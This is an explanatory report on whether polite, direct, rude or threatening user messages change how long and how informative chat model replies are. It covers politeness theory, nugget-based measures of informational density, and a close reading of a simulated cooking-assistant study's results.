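# How user politeness and tone change the length and informational density of chat model replies

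## What tone is, and what sets the length of a reply

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer messages in ordinary language. Some people greet the model and thank it, many type bare commands, and a few type insults. In the mid-2020s linguists and computer scientists began running experiments to find out whether the tone of a message changes the answer. Some of that work concerns the accuracy or general quality of the answer. This report covers only how much a model writes back, and how much of that is new and useful to the person who asked.

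Tone, in what follows, means the social manner of a message (polite, neutral, direct, rude or threatening) as distinct from what the message asks for. The two are harder to separate than the definition suggests. Here is one request in five versions:

- Hyperpolite: "I'm so sorry to bother you, and thank you for being so patient with me. Would you possibly be able to explain quantum entanglement?"
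- Polite: "Could you please explain quantum entanglement?"
- Direct: "Explain quantum entanglement."
- Rude: "Explain quantum entanglement, you useless machine."
- Threatening: "Explain quantum entanglement properly or I'll have you shut down."

The apology, the "please", the insult and the threat are manner, and removing them would not change the task. Removing "properly" would, because a user who writes it is asking for a better and probably fuller explanation, whatever their mood. The word is a mild length cue, meaning wording that itself calls for a short or a full answer. The thanks for patience are a borderline case, because they hint that the user has already struggled with the subject, and a tutor who noticed would slow down and say more. If the threatening version drew a longer reply than the direct one, nobody could tell whether the threat or the "properly" had caused it.

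Real experiments have the same problem. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) also illustrates its tones with quantum entanglement, in five versions that do not include a threat. The direct version is "Explain quantum entanglement," and the friendly one is "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?" Someone who asks for help understanding is asking to be taught, so a longer reply may be a sensible response to the content. Experimenters want pairs of prompts that differ only in tone, but mostly they get pairs that only approximate this.

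The philosopher John Searle distinguished a request's propositional content (the action the speaker wants) from its illocutionary force (whether the words amount to an order, a plea or a suggestion). *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) applied that distinction to 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025, and marked politeness separately. Thanks, "please" and similar markers appeared in 16.2% of requests in 2023 and 10.9% in 2025. These figures are only a rough guide to private use, because people choose which conversations to share and the mix of ChatGPT users changed over those two years. A handful of the prompts also attach an instruction about form to a question, such as "Answer in one word," which isn't rude but will shorten a reply far more than an insult could.

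### How a reply gets its length

The way a chat model produces text does not fix the length of its reply in advance. The model receives text, usually some instructions from the developer followed by the conversation so far and the latest message. Software splits this text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The reply ends when the software picks a special end marker, which is also in the vocabulary. Developers can also set a cap, which cuts off a reply that reaches it, even mid-sentence. Calvin University's course notes summarize the procedure as P(next token | context), the probability of the next token given everything before it.

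The user's courtesies are part of that context, and they stay there at every step. Write h₁ for the probability that the first token is the end marker, h₂ for the probability that the second one is, given that the first was not, and so on. The chance that a reply runs past n tokens is then

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

The wording of the prompt can shift each of these factors. In the middle of a sentence, h is close to zero whatever the user wrote, so its value matters mainly at natural stopping points. A model that ends its reply with probability one third at the close of each paragraph will write three paragraphs on average. If the probability falls to one quarter, the average rises to four. These numbers are invented, and no real model stops at a constant rate, but they illustrate why a small change in the probabilities could make a reply a third longer.

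Tone could also affect length through the opening of the reply. If a few friendly words make the reply slightly more likely to begin with a phrase like "here are five key ideas", the next several hundred tokens will probably cover five ideas. This makes an effect of tone on length possible but doesn't establish that one exists. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same prompt can produce replies of different lengths, so comparing one reply to a polite prompt with one reply to a rude prompt provides very little evidence.

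The context also includes earlier messages. Mehta and colleagues accounted for this by testing prompts with no earlier messages, after a polite exchange, and after an impolite one.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. At that stage the model continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good replies. Because every example reply ends, the model learns when to stop as well as what to write. Preference training then pushes the model towards replies that people, or a scoring model, rate higher. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the chat model to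 produce replies that the reward model rates higher.

Preference training is the obvious likely source of a model's tendency to give long answers. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that raters favour comprehensive, polished replies and mark down those that give minimal information. The claim is plausible, but the essay is philosophical and reports no measurements. A general preference for length would also affect replies to polite and rude users alike. To explain a difference between the two groups, training would have to link length to tone.

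### Face, courtesy and insult

Most experimenters take their categories of tone from a theory of human politeness. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) draws on Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and English to propose that speakers everywhere manage one another's "face", the public self-image that each person wants others to respect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act freely, without being imposed upon. A request threatens negative face because it imposes on the listener, and speakers use politeness to soften that threat. Other scholars have disputed how universal the scheme is.

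eLanguages' teaching exercise *social interaction and face* compares ways that someone stranded at a bus stop without money could try to get some. "Give me some money!" is bald on record, meaning that the speaker asks openly and does nothing to soften the request. "Be a pal, and lend me something till tomorrow" is positive politeness, because the speaker claims friendship. A speaker using negative politeness apologises for the intrusion and asks whether they "could possibly" borrow some money. The speaker can also stay off record by remarking aloud that they have run out of cash and hoping someone offers help.

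Some of the labels in the experiments seem not to fit these definitions. Mehta and colleagues classify "Could you please help me understand…" as positive politeness, but the indirect question and "please" are standard forms of negative politeness, and the prompt makes no claim of friendship. Their negative-politeness example adds an apology to much the same form. If the rest of their prompts resemble these two, the experiment compares different amounts of one strategy. Their annotators agreed well on which prompt belonged in which category (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this shows only that they applied the labels consistently, not that the labels fit the theory.

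Geoffrey Leech, another linguist, started from the acts in conversation that call for some politeness, such as requesting, thanking, apologising and complimenting. This approach suits the study of whole conversations, where much of the courtesy comes outside the request. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) adapted Leech's list to code how 30 people wrote to a cooking assistant. They separated direct requests ("Show me how to chop the onions") from fragments ("Next step"), conventionally indirect requests ("Can you show me…") and hints ("I'm ready to start"). The two coders, both trained linguists, agreed perfectly on thanks, compliments and "please" but poorly on direct requests, partly because there were only six and partly because one coder read the single word "start" as a direct request and the other read it as a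 fragment.

Jonathan Culpeper is the usual authority on rudeness. His *Towards an anatomy of impoliteness* (1996) built a framework "parallel but opposite" to Brown and Levinson's. Positive impoliteness attacks people's wish to be liked, for instance by snubbing them, swearing at them or calling them names. Negative impoliteness attacks their wish to be left alone and taken seriously, by condescending to them, belittling them or frightening them, for example with threats. In his later summary, Lancaster University's *Strategies*, Culpeper concedes that these broad classes have proved "far more problematic" than the specific behaviours inside them, since clear examples that fit only one class are hard to find.

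Directness is different from rudeness. "Explain quantum entanglement" is direct but not rude. One of the rude prompts in the study by Mehta and colleagues, "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway", is longer and less direct, but much ruder. Culpeper counts a bald command as impolite only when face is at stake. It is not at stake when someone shouts a warning, and hardly at stake when one cook asks another for the salt. The evidence Culpeper reviews is mixed on whether more direct language causes more offence, and an implied insult can hurt as much as an explicit one.

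Requests can also be indirect without being polite. In Šekrst and Karlić's corpus, indirect requests grew from 34.3% to 41.7% of the total while politeness markers became rarer. The growth came largely from sentence fragments and text pasted in with no instruction. These leave the model to infer what the user wants, which is convenient but not especially polite. Courteous-sounding requests such as "Can you translate this?" fell from about a quarter of indirect requests to an eighth.

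If an experiment puts commands and insults in one "impolite" group, readers can't tell which of them changed the result. The simulated impolite users of Elsweiler and colleagues give brusque commands, withhold thanks, complain and call the assistant an idiot, all in the same conversations. The study has five user styles, and one is curt without being insulting, which helps separate the effect of curtness from that of insults.

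These ideas fit software awkwardly. In Lancaster University's *Definitions of Impoliteness*, Culpeper defines impoliteness as depending on context and on real or presumed offence to somebody, but Šekrst and Karlić hold that a chatbot has no face to threaten. Experiments on chat models can set aside whether a chatbot can be offended, because "rude" in these experiments means wording that a person would normally find rude.

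Politeness also needs to be separated from engagement, which researchers define as showing interest and asking for more. Elsweiler and colleagues added a category to Leech's scheme for questions such as "When do I add the stock?", reasoning that such questions can increase politeness by signaling interest in continuing the conversation. That is reasonable as linguistics, but it complicates measuring replies, because a question about stock requests more information and "thank you" does not. Any competent assistant should give more text to a user who keeps asking questions, so the extra length should not be attributed to politeness.

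### How much is enough

The standard account of how much a speaker should say comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which treats conversation as a cooperative activity governed by maxims. The maxim of quantity has two halves. The first is that a speaker should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, and the second is that they should be no more informative than that. For example, if someone mending a car asks for four screws, a helper should hand over four, "rather than two or six". Grice had doubts about the second half because too much information might only waste time, though it can also confuse people or leave them looking for a point that is not there.

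Grice listed "Be brief" under manner, which concerns how a speaker puts things, rather than under quantity. The distinction is useful because a reply can contain exactly the facts the user needed and still use three times the necessary words, or it can be concise but full of facts nobody wanted. Grice treated "Be polite" as a social maxim outside his main scheme. On this account, two users with the same purpose need the same information, however politely they ask. A difference between their replies is not necessarily a fault, though, because a curt command may be a fair sign that the user is in a hurry and needs less.

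Tone may affect a reply's length, the amount of information in it, and its informational density, which is the amount of information per word. A word count measures only length, and the three can change in different directions. Suppose a direct request draws a 100-word reply containing five useful facts, and a hyperpolite version draws a 200-word reply containing seven. The length doubles and the information rises by 40%, but the density falls from 5 facts per 100 words to 3.5.

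## How length and informational density are measured

Researchers report the length of replies in several units, not all of which allow comparisons between models. Words are the easiest to picture. Elsweiler and colleagues counted the words their cooking assistant wrote at each step of a recipe. Word counts suit ordinary English prose but not computer code, or languages such as Chinese that put no spaces between words. Character counts are cruder but work for any text. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) compared 76 models by character count in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, excluding the symbols for bold type and headings.

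Studies of cost usually count billed output tokens, as reported by the provider's API. Each provider has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. One tokenizer might treat "entanglement" as a single token while another splits it into three, so the same reply could have different token counts on two models. For this reason, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, mainly compare tones within one model. They also count words and characters. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, avoid the problem by testing only GPT-4-Turbo.

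Billed tokens can also include text that the user never sees, because many newer models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer and providers generally charge for it. If a rude prompt raised the billed count, the model might have reasoned for longer and then given the same reply. Total tokens are therefore the right measure of cost, but only the visible text shows how much the user has to read. Kumar and Dobariya set the hidden-reasoning budget of their two Gemini models to zero and told every model to show its steps. They describe no such setting for GPT-5-nano, which also reasons before answering, so its counts probably mix hidden and visible text. Borisov and colleagues excluded hidden reasoning wherever the provider reported it separately.

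Reply lengths also vary widely, mostly because requests differ. In the experiment by Alavi and colleagues, replies averaged about 490 tokens with a standard deviation of about 292. The distribution is usually lopsided, with many short replies and a few very long ones. If three replies have 20, 40 and 400 words, their mean is 153, which is far from all three lengths because the long reply raises it. Borisov and colleagues used medians, and the median here is 40. Elsweiler and colleagues analysed log(words + 1), adding 1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero for empty replies. On a log scale, the step from 20 words to 40 is as large as the step from 200 to 400, so the analysis estimates proportional differences ("60% longer") instead of differences in words. Converting the average logarithm back into words gives about 69 for these three replies.

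None of these units shows whether a reply is too long. To measure excess length, Borisov and colleagues collected 304 prompts that need only a short answer and wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each. A reply's score is the number of characters beyond that minimum, or zero if there are none. For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" the minimum is "Jupiter", and a reply that also gives the planet's diameter scores badly. The score makes sense for questions like this one, but it would be little help with a request to explain quantum entanglement, which has no obvious minimum. It also counts true and interesting facts as excess along with the padding, and separating the two requires counting the facts.

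### Counting nuggets

The standard unit comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. In 2003 Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, described a trial of systems that answered questions such as "What is mold?" A good answer to such a question contains several facts and could put them in many ways, so the evaluation needed a way to give partial credit. It worked like this:

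1. An assessor read all the systems' answers, along with a definition by the question's author, and listed the relevant facts, or "information nuggets". A fact qualified if the assessor could decide, yes or no, whether an answer contained it.
2. The assessor marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good definition had to include them.
3. The assessor went through each answer and marked the nuggets it contained. A nugget that appeared twice counted once.

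The assessor looks for the fact and not for particular words, which *NuggetIndex* (2026) counts as an advantage over matching strings of text.

The share of the vital nuggets that an answer contains is its recall. Recall alone is a poor score, because a system could get full marks on every question by returning its entire document collection. The obvious counterweight is the share of an answer's facts that belong on the list, but that requires someone to count every fact in the answer, and assessors found this "unworkable". Voorhees used length instead. Each answer received an allowance of 100 characters, excluding spaces, for every nugget it contained. An answer within its allowance scored 1, and a longer one scored

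1 − (length − allowance) / length = allowance / length.

For long answers, this measure is the number of nuggets per 100 characters, so it included a form of informational density from the start. In Grice's terms, recall measures whether an answer gives enough information, and the length penalty discourages giving more than enough.

Language models now do much of the work of extracting nuggets and checking answers for them. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) evaluated systems that search a document collection and write an answer from what they find. GPT-4o read the relevant documents and listed up to 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each. It labelled each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the researchers kept the top 20. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported each nugget fully, partly or not at all. Human assessors needed about two and a half hours per question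 to write such a list from scratch. *FreshStack* (2025) also uses GPT-4o to extract nuggets, from answers on the programming site Stack Overflow. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes nugget methods as the standard for judging long answers.

The cooking study counts nuggets without an answer key. Elsweiler and colleagues define a nugget as an atomic, useful piece of information that has not already appeared in the text being counted. They combined everything the assistant wrote at one recipe step and had a DeepSeek model count the nuggets. This is close to the open-ended count that Voorhees's assessors could not manage, although it is presumably easier when the text is only a few dozen words long. The method credits useful facts that an answer key might have missed, but it relies heavily on the counter's judgement of what is useful and where one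 fact ends and the next begins.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how to soft-boil an egg. Here is an invented reply with its nuggets numbered:

> Lower the egg into boiling water (1) and cook it for six minutes (2). Then use iced water (3) to stop the cooking (4).

The reply has 20 words and four nuggets, so its density is 20 nuggets per 100 words. Another coder might count the iced water and its purpose as one nugget, which would lower the density to 15. So densities from two studies are comparable only if both studies divide text into nuggets in the same way.

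The same reply could include 20 more words of padding: "Great question! Remember, six minutes is all it needs. Let me know if you have other questions, and enjoy breakfast!" The padding only repeats the cooking time already given, so it adds no new nuggets.

Adding these 20 words of content instead would add three nuggets: "Use an egg straight from the fridge. A very large egg needs another minute. An older egg peels more easily."

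Marginal density is 100 × (extra nuggets) / (extra words), and it describes only the addition:

| Version | Words | Nuggets | Nuggets per 100 words | Marginal density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 4 | 20 | n/a |
| With padding | 40 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| With new content | 40 | 7 | 17.5 | 15 |

Density fell in both cases, even though every sentence in the second addition was informative. The density of the longer reply is the average of the original's density and the addition's, weighted by word count, so it falls whenever the addition is less dense than the original. Replies often begin with the main facts, so most become less dense as they grow. A lower density is therefore weak evidence of padding. A marginal density near zero is much better evidence, though a repeated safety warning would also score zero and might be worth including.

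If one tone draws longer replies, those replies will tend to be less dense just because they are longer. A fairer comparison would count the nuggets each tone gets in replies of the same length.

Published densities can also look inconsistent with the figures beside them. For DeepSeek answering hyperpolite users, Elsweiler and colleagues report 69.9 words and 2.03 nuggets per step. Dividing nuggets by words gives 2.9 nuggets per 100 words, but their table lists 1.61. This is probably because the word figure is an average converted back from the log scale, which keeps very long replies from dominating, while the density comes from a separate statistical model in which long replies carry more weight. The density column is therefore a better source for this study's densities than a calculation from the other two columns.

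### Checking the automatic counter

Before relying on the counter, Elsweiler and colleagues compared it with two human coders on 158 recipe steps. They deliberately included awkward cases, such as apologies with no information and replies that repeated a fact in different words.

The counter's results had a correlation of 0.70 with the human counts, so it agreed with the two human coders about as well as they agreed with each other (0.73). This is reassuring about the counter but less so about the concept being measured, since a correlation of 0.73 means that one coder's counts account for only about half of the variation in the other's. The choice of test cases may also have raised the correlations, because bare apologies obviously contain no information, and such easy zeros tend to increase agreement.

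The counter's result was on average 0.80 nuggets above or below the human count (the mean absolute error). Replies in the main experiment average about two nuggets, so if the error was similar there, it was about 40% of a typical count. A reply that a person would credit with two nuggets could easily be counted as having one or three. The counter is therefore not reliable enough to decide which of two individual replies is more informative.

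Random counting errors affect an average less than they affect the count for a single reply. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 0.80 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1. The error in the average of n replies is then about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 replies and 0.03 for 1,000. Elsweiler and colleagues simulated 1,200 conversations for each combination of user style and model, so random miscounting should have had little effect on their averages.

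Systematic error doesn't shrink in this way. The counter had a bias of −0.22, which presumably means it found about a fifth of a nugget fewer than the humans did. If it undercounts equally for every user style, the bias cancels out of any difference between them. But if it misses more facts in long replies than in short ones, long replies would seem more padded than they are, which would exaggerate the study's finding that length grows faster than information. Elsweiler and colleagues give one overall figure for the bias and do not break it down by style or length. The widest gaps between user styles are around half a nugget, and a bias of this size probably couldn't produce those by itself. Some other gaps are a tenth of a nugget or less and deserve much less confidence.

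The researchers also ran the counter three times and got a consistency score of 0.994 out of 1. The counter gives nearly the same answer each time, but it could be consistently wrong.

Pradeep and colleagues similarly found that a fully automatic method agreed better with methods involving people on average scores than on single questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. When they ranked whole systems by average score, the automatic method had a tau of 0.887 with a method in which people edited the nuggets and marked the answers, and 0.727 with a fully manual one. When they ranked the answers to a single question, the average tau was only 0.36 to 0.54. They conclude that the automatic method is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

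### Other measures of content

Mehta and colleagues did not count nuggets, but calculated a "conciseness" score by dividing the number of unique semantic clusters in a reply (groups of text that software judges similar in meaning) by its total number of tokens. A cluster is more like a topic than a fact. The six-minute cooking time and the extra minute for a very large egg could easily fall into one cluster, even though a user cooking a very large egg needs both facts to avoid undercooking it.

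The published values are also hard to interpret. The highest is 0.563, which would mean more than one cluster for every two tokens, or over 110 in a reply of 200 tokens. Ordinary prose doesn't contain that many separate ideas, so either the clusters are little bigger than words or the researchers rescaled the scores. Mehta and colleagues list k-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance, among their tools. If they used it here with a fixed number, the score would be a constant divided by length. Conciseness is also only one of eight scores that they average into their measure of quality, so a gain in another score can hide a large change in conciseness.

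Alavi and colleagues used embeddings to test whether polite and non-polite versions of a prompt drew replies with the same content. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Paired replies had an average similarity of 0.78, which they read as close to paraphrase.

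That reading is too generous. The conventional threshold for a paraphrase, about 0.8, comes from a benchmark of sentence pairs, not replies several hundred words long. The embedding model they used, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, by default ignores everything after roughly the first 256 tokens, and the average reply was almost twice that length. Unless the researchers worked around this limit, the comparison left out much of the text in which a longer reply might have added something. Similarity is also symmetrical, so even a perfect measure could not show which of two replies contains more information. Both long versions of the egg reply would probably score as similar to the original, although only one of them adds any facts. Alavi and colleagues also asked people to rate the quality of replies, but each person saw only one reply and could not notice what another version included.

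Kumar and Dobariya used multiple-choice questions, which have the advantage of definite right answers. Their efficiency measure is

(proportion correct) / (average output tokens) × 100,000,

which gives the number of correct answers per 100,000 tokens. Accuracy varied by no more than three percentage points between tones while token counts varied much more, so the measure mostly tracks length. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rude tone was the most efficient, with about 121 correct answers per 100,000 tokens against 113 for the neutral tone. It was also the least accurate of the seven tones, with about 14 more wrong answers than neutral on the set of 570 questions. A model that replied with one random letter, at one token each, would get a quarter of the questions right and score 25,000. The measure also ignores whatever the explanation before the answer contains.

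Nugget density, like any ratio with length in the denominator, tends to reward short replies. The reply "Six minutes" has one nugget in two words, a density of 50, but omits whether the water should be boiling first. Kumar and Dobariya also offer a comparison that avoids this problem. One tone beats another only if it is at least as accurate, uses no more tokens, and is strictly better on at least one of the two measures. If a tone saves tokens but loses accuracy, neither tone wins and the trade-off remains visible. Experiments on open-ended replies could apply the same rule to nuggets and words.

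### Density, usefulness and truth

A dense reply can still be useless. The cooking study gives every nugget the same weight, whether it concerns the oven temperature or the history of béchamel sauce, and its simulated users could not try the advice in a kitchen. Elsweiler and colleagues acknowledge that nuggets are not the same as utility and say future work should test whether they correlate with task success and user satisfaction. Separating vital nuggets from welcome but inessential ones, as Voorhees did, would help a little, but what is vital depends on what the user already knows.

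A dense reply can also be false. If the egg reply said "sixteen minutes" instead of "six minutes", it would be wrong, but its density would still be 20. Some ratings of verbosity also ignore accuracy. *SAGE* (2025), which tests chat agents on simulated users, includes a scale on which a wrong answer can still earn the best mark for succinctness, and a very long answer counts as verbose even if the length comes from "rich and insightful detail". Some facts, such as the name of a company's chief executive, are true only for a time, so *NuggetIndex* stores the period for which each nugget is valid. The cooking study's definition of a nugget does not mention accuracy, so its counts measure how much the assistant told the user, including anything it got wrong.

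## Five user styles in simulated cooking conversations

Elsweiler and colleagues' January 2026 cooking study reports length, nuggets and density for the same conversations, so it shows how closely the three vary together. The researchers sorted real people into groups by how they wrote to a cooking assistant. They then had a language model imitate each group, plus an invented rude one, in thousands of conversations with other models. All the measurements of replies come from these simulated conversations.

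### The people behind the profiles

The human conversations came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Cooking with Conversation* (Frummet, Speggiorin and colleagues, 2024), in which 48 native English speakers from Britain and the United States worked through a recipe by chat. A researcher typed the assistant's replies, and the participants learned this only afterwards. They read each step, imagined doing it instead of actually cooking, and asked whatever came to mind.

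With half of the participants, the hidden researcher answered messages but volunteered nothing. Elsweiler and colleagues used these "passive" conversations because most current assistants behave that way. They count 30 of them, but Frummet and colleagues' figures imply 24 (989 messages, at an average of 41.21 per conversation). It is unclear where the other six came from. The users' messages averaged 5.4 words.

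For each person, Elsweiler and colleagues counted the thanks, apologies, questions and other coded acts, and rescaled the counts so that common acts did not swamp rare ones. They then ran k-means, an algorithm that puts each person in the group whose average they most resemble. A rule of thumb suggested three or four groups. They chose four, which left one person alone in a group, because they thought that person's style was probably commoner in the wider population. The four groups, and the invented fifth, are:

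- Hyperpolite (1 person). Thanks, praises and acknowledges often, asks many questions ("do the basil leaves need to be organic?") and hints at being ready instead of saying "next". This was the only participant to apologise to the assistant, and never once wrote "please".
- Polite and engaged (7 people). Thanks and praises moderately often, forgives the assistant's apologies ("no worries") and uses "please" more than any other group ("Thanks, next step please").
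- Engagement-seeking (6 people). Asks a wide range of questions ("Do I need to remove the zest?") with some thanks and very little "please".
- Hyperefficient (16 people). Asks the fewest questions, rarely thanks, and moves along with "next".
- Impolite (nobody). Gives brusque commands, complains ("This is irrelevant!"), insults the assistant and moves on abruptly. No participant behaved like this, so the researchers assembled the profile from Culpeper's catalogue of impolite behaviour.

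The groups already combine politeness with curiosity. The researchers also clustered people on total counts rather than rates per message, so someone who wrote 60 messages had more chances to say thanks and ask questions than someone who wrote 20. Part of the difference between hyperpolite and hyperefficient users may be how much they typed.

### How the simulation worked

In each simulated conversation, one language model wrote the user's messages and another wrote the assistant's. The researchers took the six recipes from the human experiment, including duck à l'orange, cheese soufflé and apple pie, and split them into steps. For every step they prepared neutrally worded questions about the task ("How deep should the scoring be?"), the science ("How does scoring influence fat rendering?") and the history ("When did béchamel originate?"). A step then ran as follows:

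1. The user model had a description of its profile, including how readily that sort of person thanks, apologises and so on, and one of the prepared questions. It wrote a message in character and recorded whether it wanted to go on to the next step.
2. The assistant model received the recipe step, the conversation so far and the new message, and replied as a knowledgeable cook. In about 15% of cases, particularly for science and history questions, its instructions were to apologise for having no answer.
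3. The exchange continued until the user wanted to move on or had asked two questions about the step.

The assistant was DeepSeek-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. These are open-weight models (anyone can download them) from 2024 and early 2025. They have 7 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the leading commercial models. The paper does not name the model that played the user. With five profiles, six recipes, three assistants and 200 conversations per combination, there were 18,000 conversations in total.

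The assistant had to list the politeness strategies in each of its replies, which an ordinary cooking app would not require. This may have made the models focus more on politeness than they otherwise would, which could have affected the results.

### What each profile received

The table gives the study's estimates per recipe step, adjusted for differences between recipes. Each figure covers everything the assistant wrote at that step, which may be more than one reply.

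| Assistant | User profile | Words | Nuggets | Nuggets per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | Hyperpolite | 69.9 | 2.03 | 1.61 |
| DeepSeek-8B | Polite and engaged | 50.2 | 1.87 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-8B | Engagement-seeking | 76.9 | 2.16 | 1.61 |
| DeepSeek-8B | Hyperefficient | 42.6 | 1.59 | 1.93 |
| DeepSeek-8B | Impolite | 66.2 | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hyperpolite | 67.9 | 2.11 | 1.79 |
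| Llama-3.1-8B | Polite and engaged | 53.2 | 2.03 | 2.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Engagement-seeking | 69.8 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hyperefficient | 42.8 | 1.87 | 2.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Impolite | 63.2 | 2.11 | 1.94 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Hyperpolite | 53.0 | 1.93 | 2.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Polite and engaged | 38.3 | 1.68 | 2.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Engagement-seeking | 57.5 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Hyperefficient | 30.3 | 1.46 | 2.45 |
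| Qwen-2.5-7B | Impolite | 44.4 | 1.63 | 1.98 |

All three models wrote the most text for engagement-seeking users, followed by hyperpolite, impolite, polite-and-engaged, and hyperefficient users. Length didn't follow courtesy, since impolite users ranked third and engagement-seeking users were only moderately courteous but asked a lot.

The widest gap is between engagement-seeking and hyperefficient users. Engagement-seeking users got 63% to 89% more words, depending on the model, but only 21% to 38% more nuggets, so they had to read considerably more words per nugget. Elsweiler and colleagues write that changing profile can "more than double" the length, but the largest increase in their own range is about 90%.

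The paper's text differs from its table in a few other places, and the table is more reliable. In the table, impolite users got longer replies than polite and engaged users on every model (66.2 words against 50.2 on DeepSeek). A later passage matches this, but in the summary of the length results, impolite users typically got shorter replies. The least dense replies went to impolite users on DeepSeek and Qwen and to hyperpolite users on Llama, whereas according to the density summary they went to engagement-seeking users. Hyperefficient users did get the densest replies on all three models, although their lead over polite and engaged users was not statistically significant on DeepSeek and Qwen.

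Rudeness also affected information less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. On DeepSeek, impolite users got fewer nuggets than polite and engaged ones (1.73 against 1.87). On Qwen, the difference was not significant. On Llama, impolite users got more nuggets (2.11 against 2.03), and this difference was significant.

The confidence intervals on length are very narrow, at less than one word either side, but this mostly reflects the number of simulation runs. The intervals don't measure how the results would change with six different recipes or a second hyperpolite person to imitate.

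### Why the densities look too low

Every row of the table has the mismatch already noted for hyperpolite users on DeepSeek. Dividing nuggets by words gives a density 1.7 to 2 times the reported one.

The likely reason is that the word counts were converted back from the log scale. This gives roughly a geometric mean, which is also the label for such figures in RDocumentation's example R code. A geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean unless all the values are the same, and much lower when a few values are very large.

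Suppose one step has 20 words and one nugget, and another has 180 words and three nuggets. The average number of nuggets is 2 and the geometric mean length is √(20 × 180) = 60 words, so dividing gives 3.3 nuggets per 100 words. But together the steps have four nuggets in 200 words, or 2 per 100. The study's density comes from a model of nuggets per word, fitted to the individual steps, and should be much closer to this pooled figure.

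If this explanation is right, step lengths must vary enormously to produce a ratio of 1.7 to 2, with many very short steps and some very long ones. You would expect that if some steps contained little more than "next" and others had two full answers.

### What the extra words contained

The next table gives the marginal density for three pairs of profiles. (Small mismatches with the first table are due to rounding.)

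| Comparison | Assistant | Extra words | Extra nuggets | Nuggets per 100 extra words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-seeking over hyperefficient | DeepSeek-8B | 34.3 | 0.57 | 1.7 |
| Engagement-seeking over hyperefficient | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0 | 0.39 | 1.4 |
| Engagement-seeking over hyperefficient | Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.1 | 0.56 | 2.1 |
| Hyperpolite over polite and engaged | DeepSeek-8B | 19.7 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
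| Hyperpolite over polite and engaged | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.7 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Hyperpolite over polite and engaged | Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.7 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Impolite over hyperefficient | DeepSeek-8B | 23.6 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| Impolite over hyperefficient | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.4 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| Impolite over hyperefficient | Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.1 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

The extra words were 44% as dense as replies to hyperefficient users on DeepSeek, 33% as dense on Llama and 43% on Qwen. These percentages compare densities calculated from the geometric word counts. On DeepSeek, those densities are 1.7 for the extra words (first row) and 3.7 for replies to hyperefficient users. The reported density of 1.93 for hyperefficient users on DeepSeek was calculated differently, so comparing it with the 1.7 would wrongly suggest that the extra words were nearly as informative as the rest.

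The density of the extra text can also be estimated by first dividing nuggets by the reported density. This gives an implied ordinary average of about 134 words for engagement-seeking users on DeepSeek and 82 for hyperefficient ones. The marginal density is then about 1.1, or 57% of the reported 1.93. The same calculation gives 35% for Llama and 57% for Qwen. So the extra text still added information, but only between a third and three fifths as much per word as the text that hyperefficient users got.

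Hyperpolite users get longer replies than polite and engaged ones, but the extra words are closer to padding, at least on DeepSeek and Llama. The Llama figure of 0.5 rests on a difference of 0.08 nuggets, so it is better read as "very little" than as a precise measurement.

Elsweiler and colleagues also plotted nuggets against words for individual steps and drew smoothed curves through the points. For all three models, nuggets rise steeply over the first few tens of words and then level off. After 50 to 100 words, further text often adds less than half a nugget. The researchers interpret this as diminishing returns, since additional words tend to be elaboration, formatting or hedging once the assistant has answered the question.

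That interpretation is reasonable, but the curves compare different steps rather than following one reply as it gets longer. An answer about the origin of béchamel might need 100 words to give one solid fact, while an answer about oven temperature needs ten. Any undercounting of nuggets in long passages would also flatten the curves. The result does not establish that a model told to stop at 75 words would lose almost no information.

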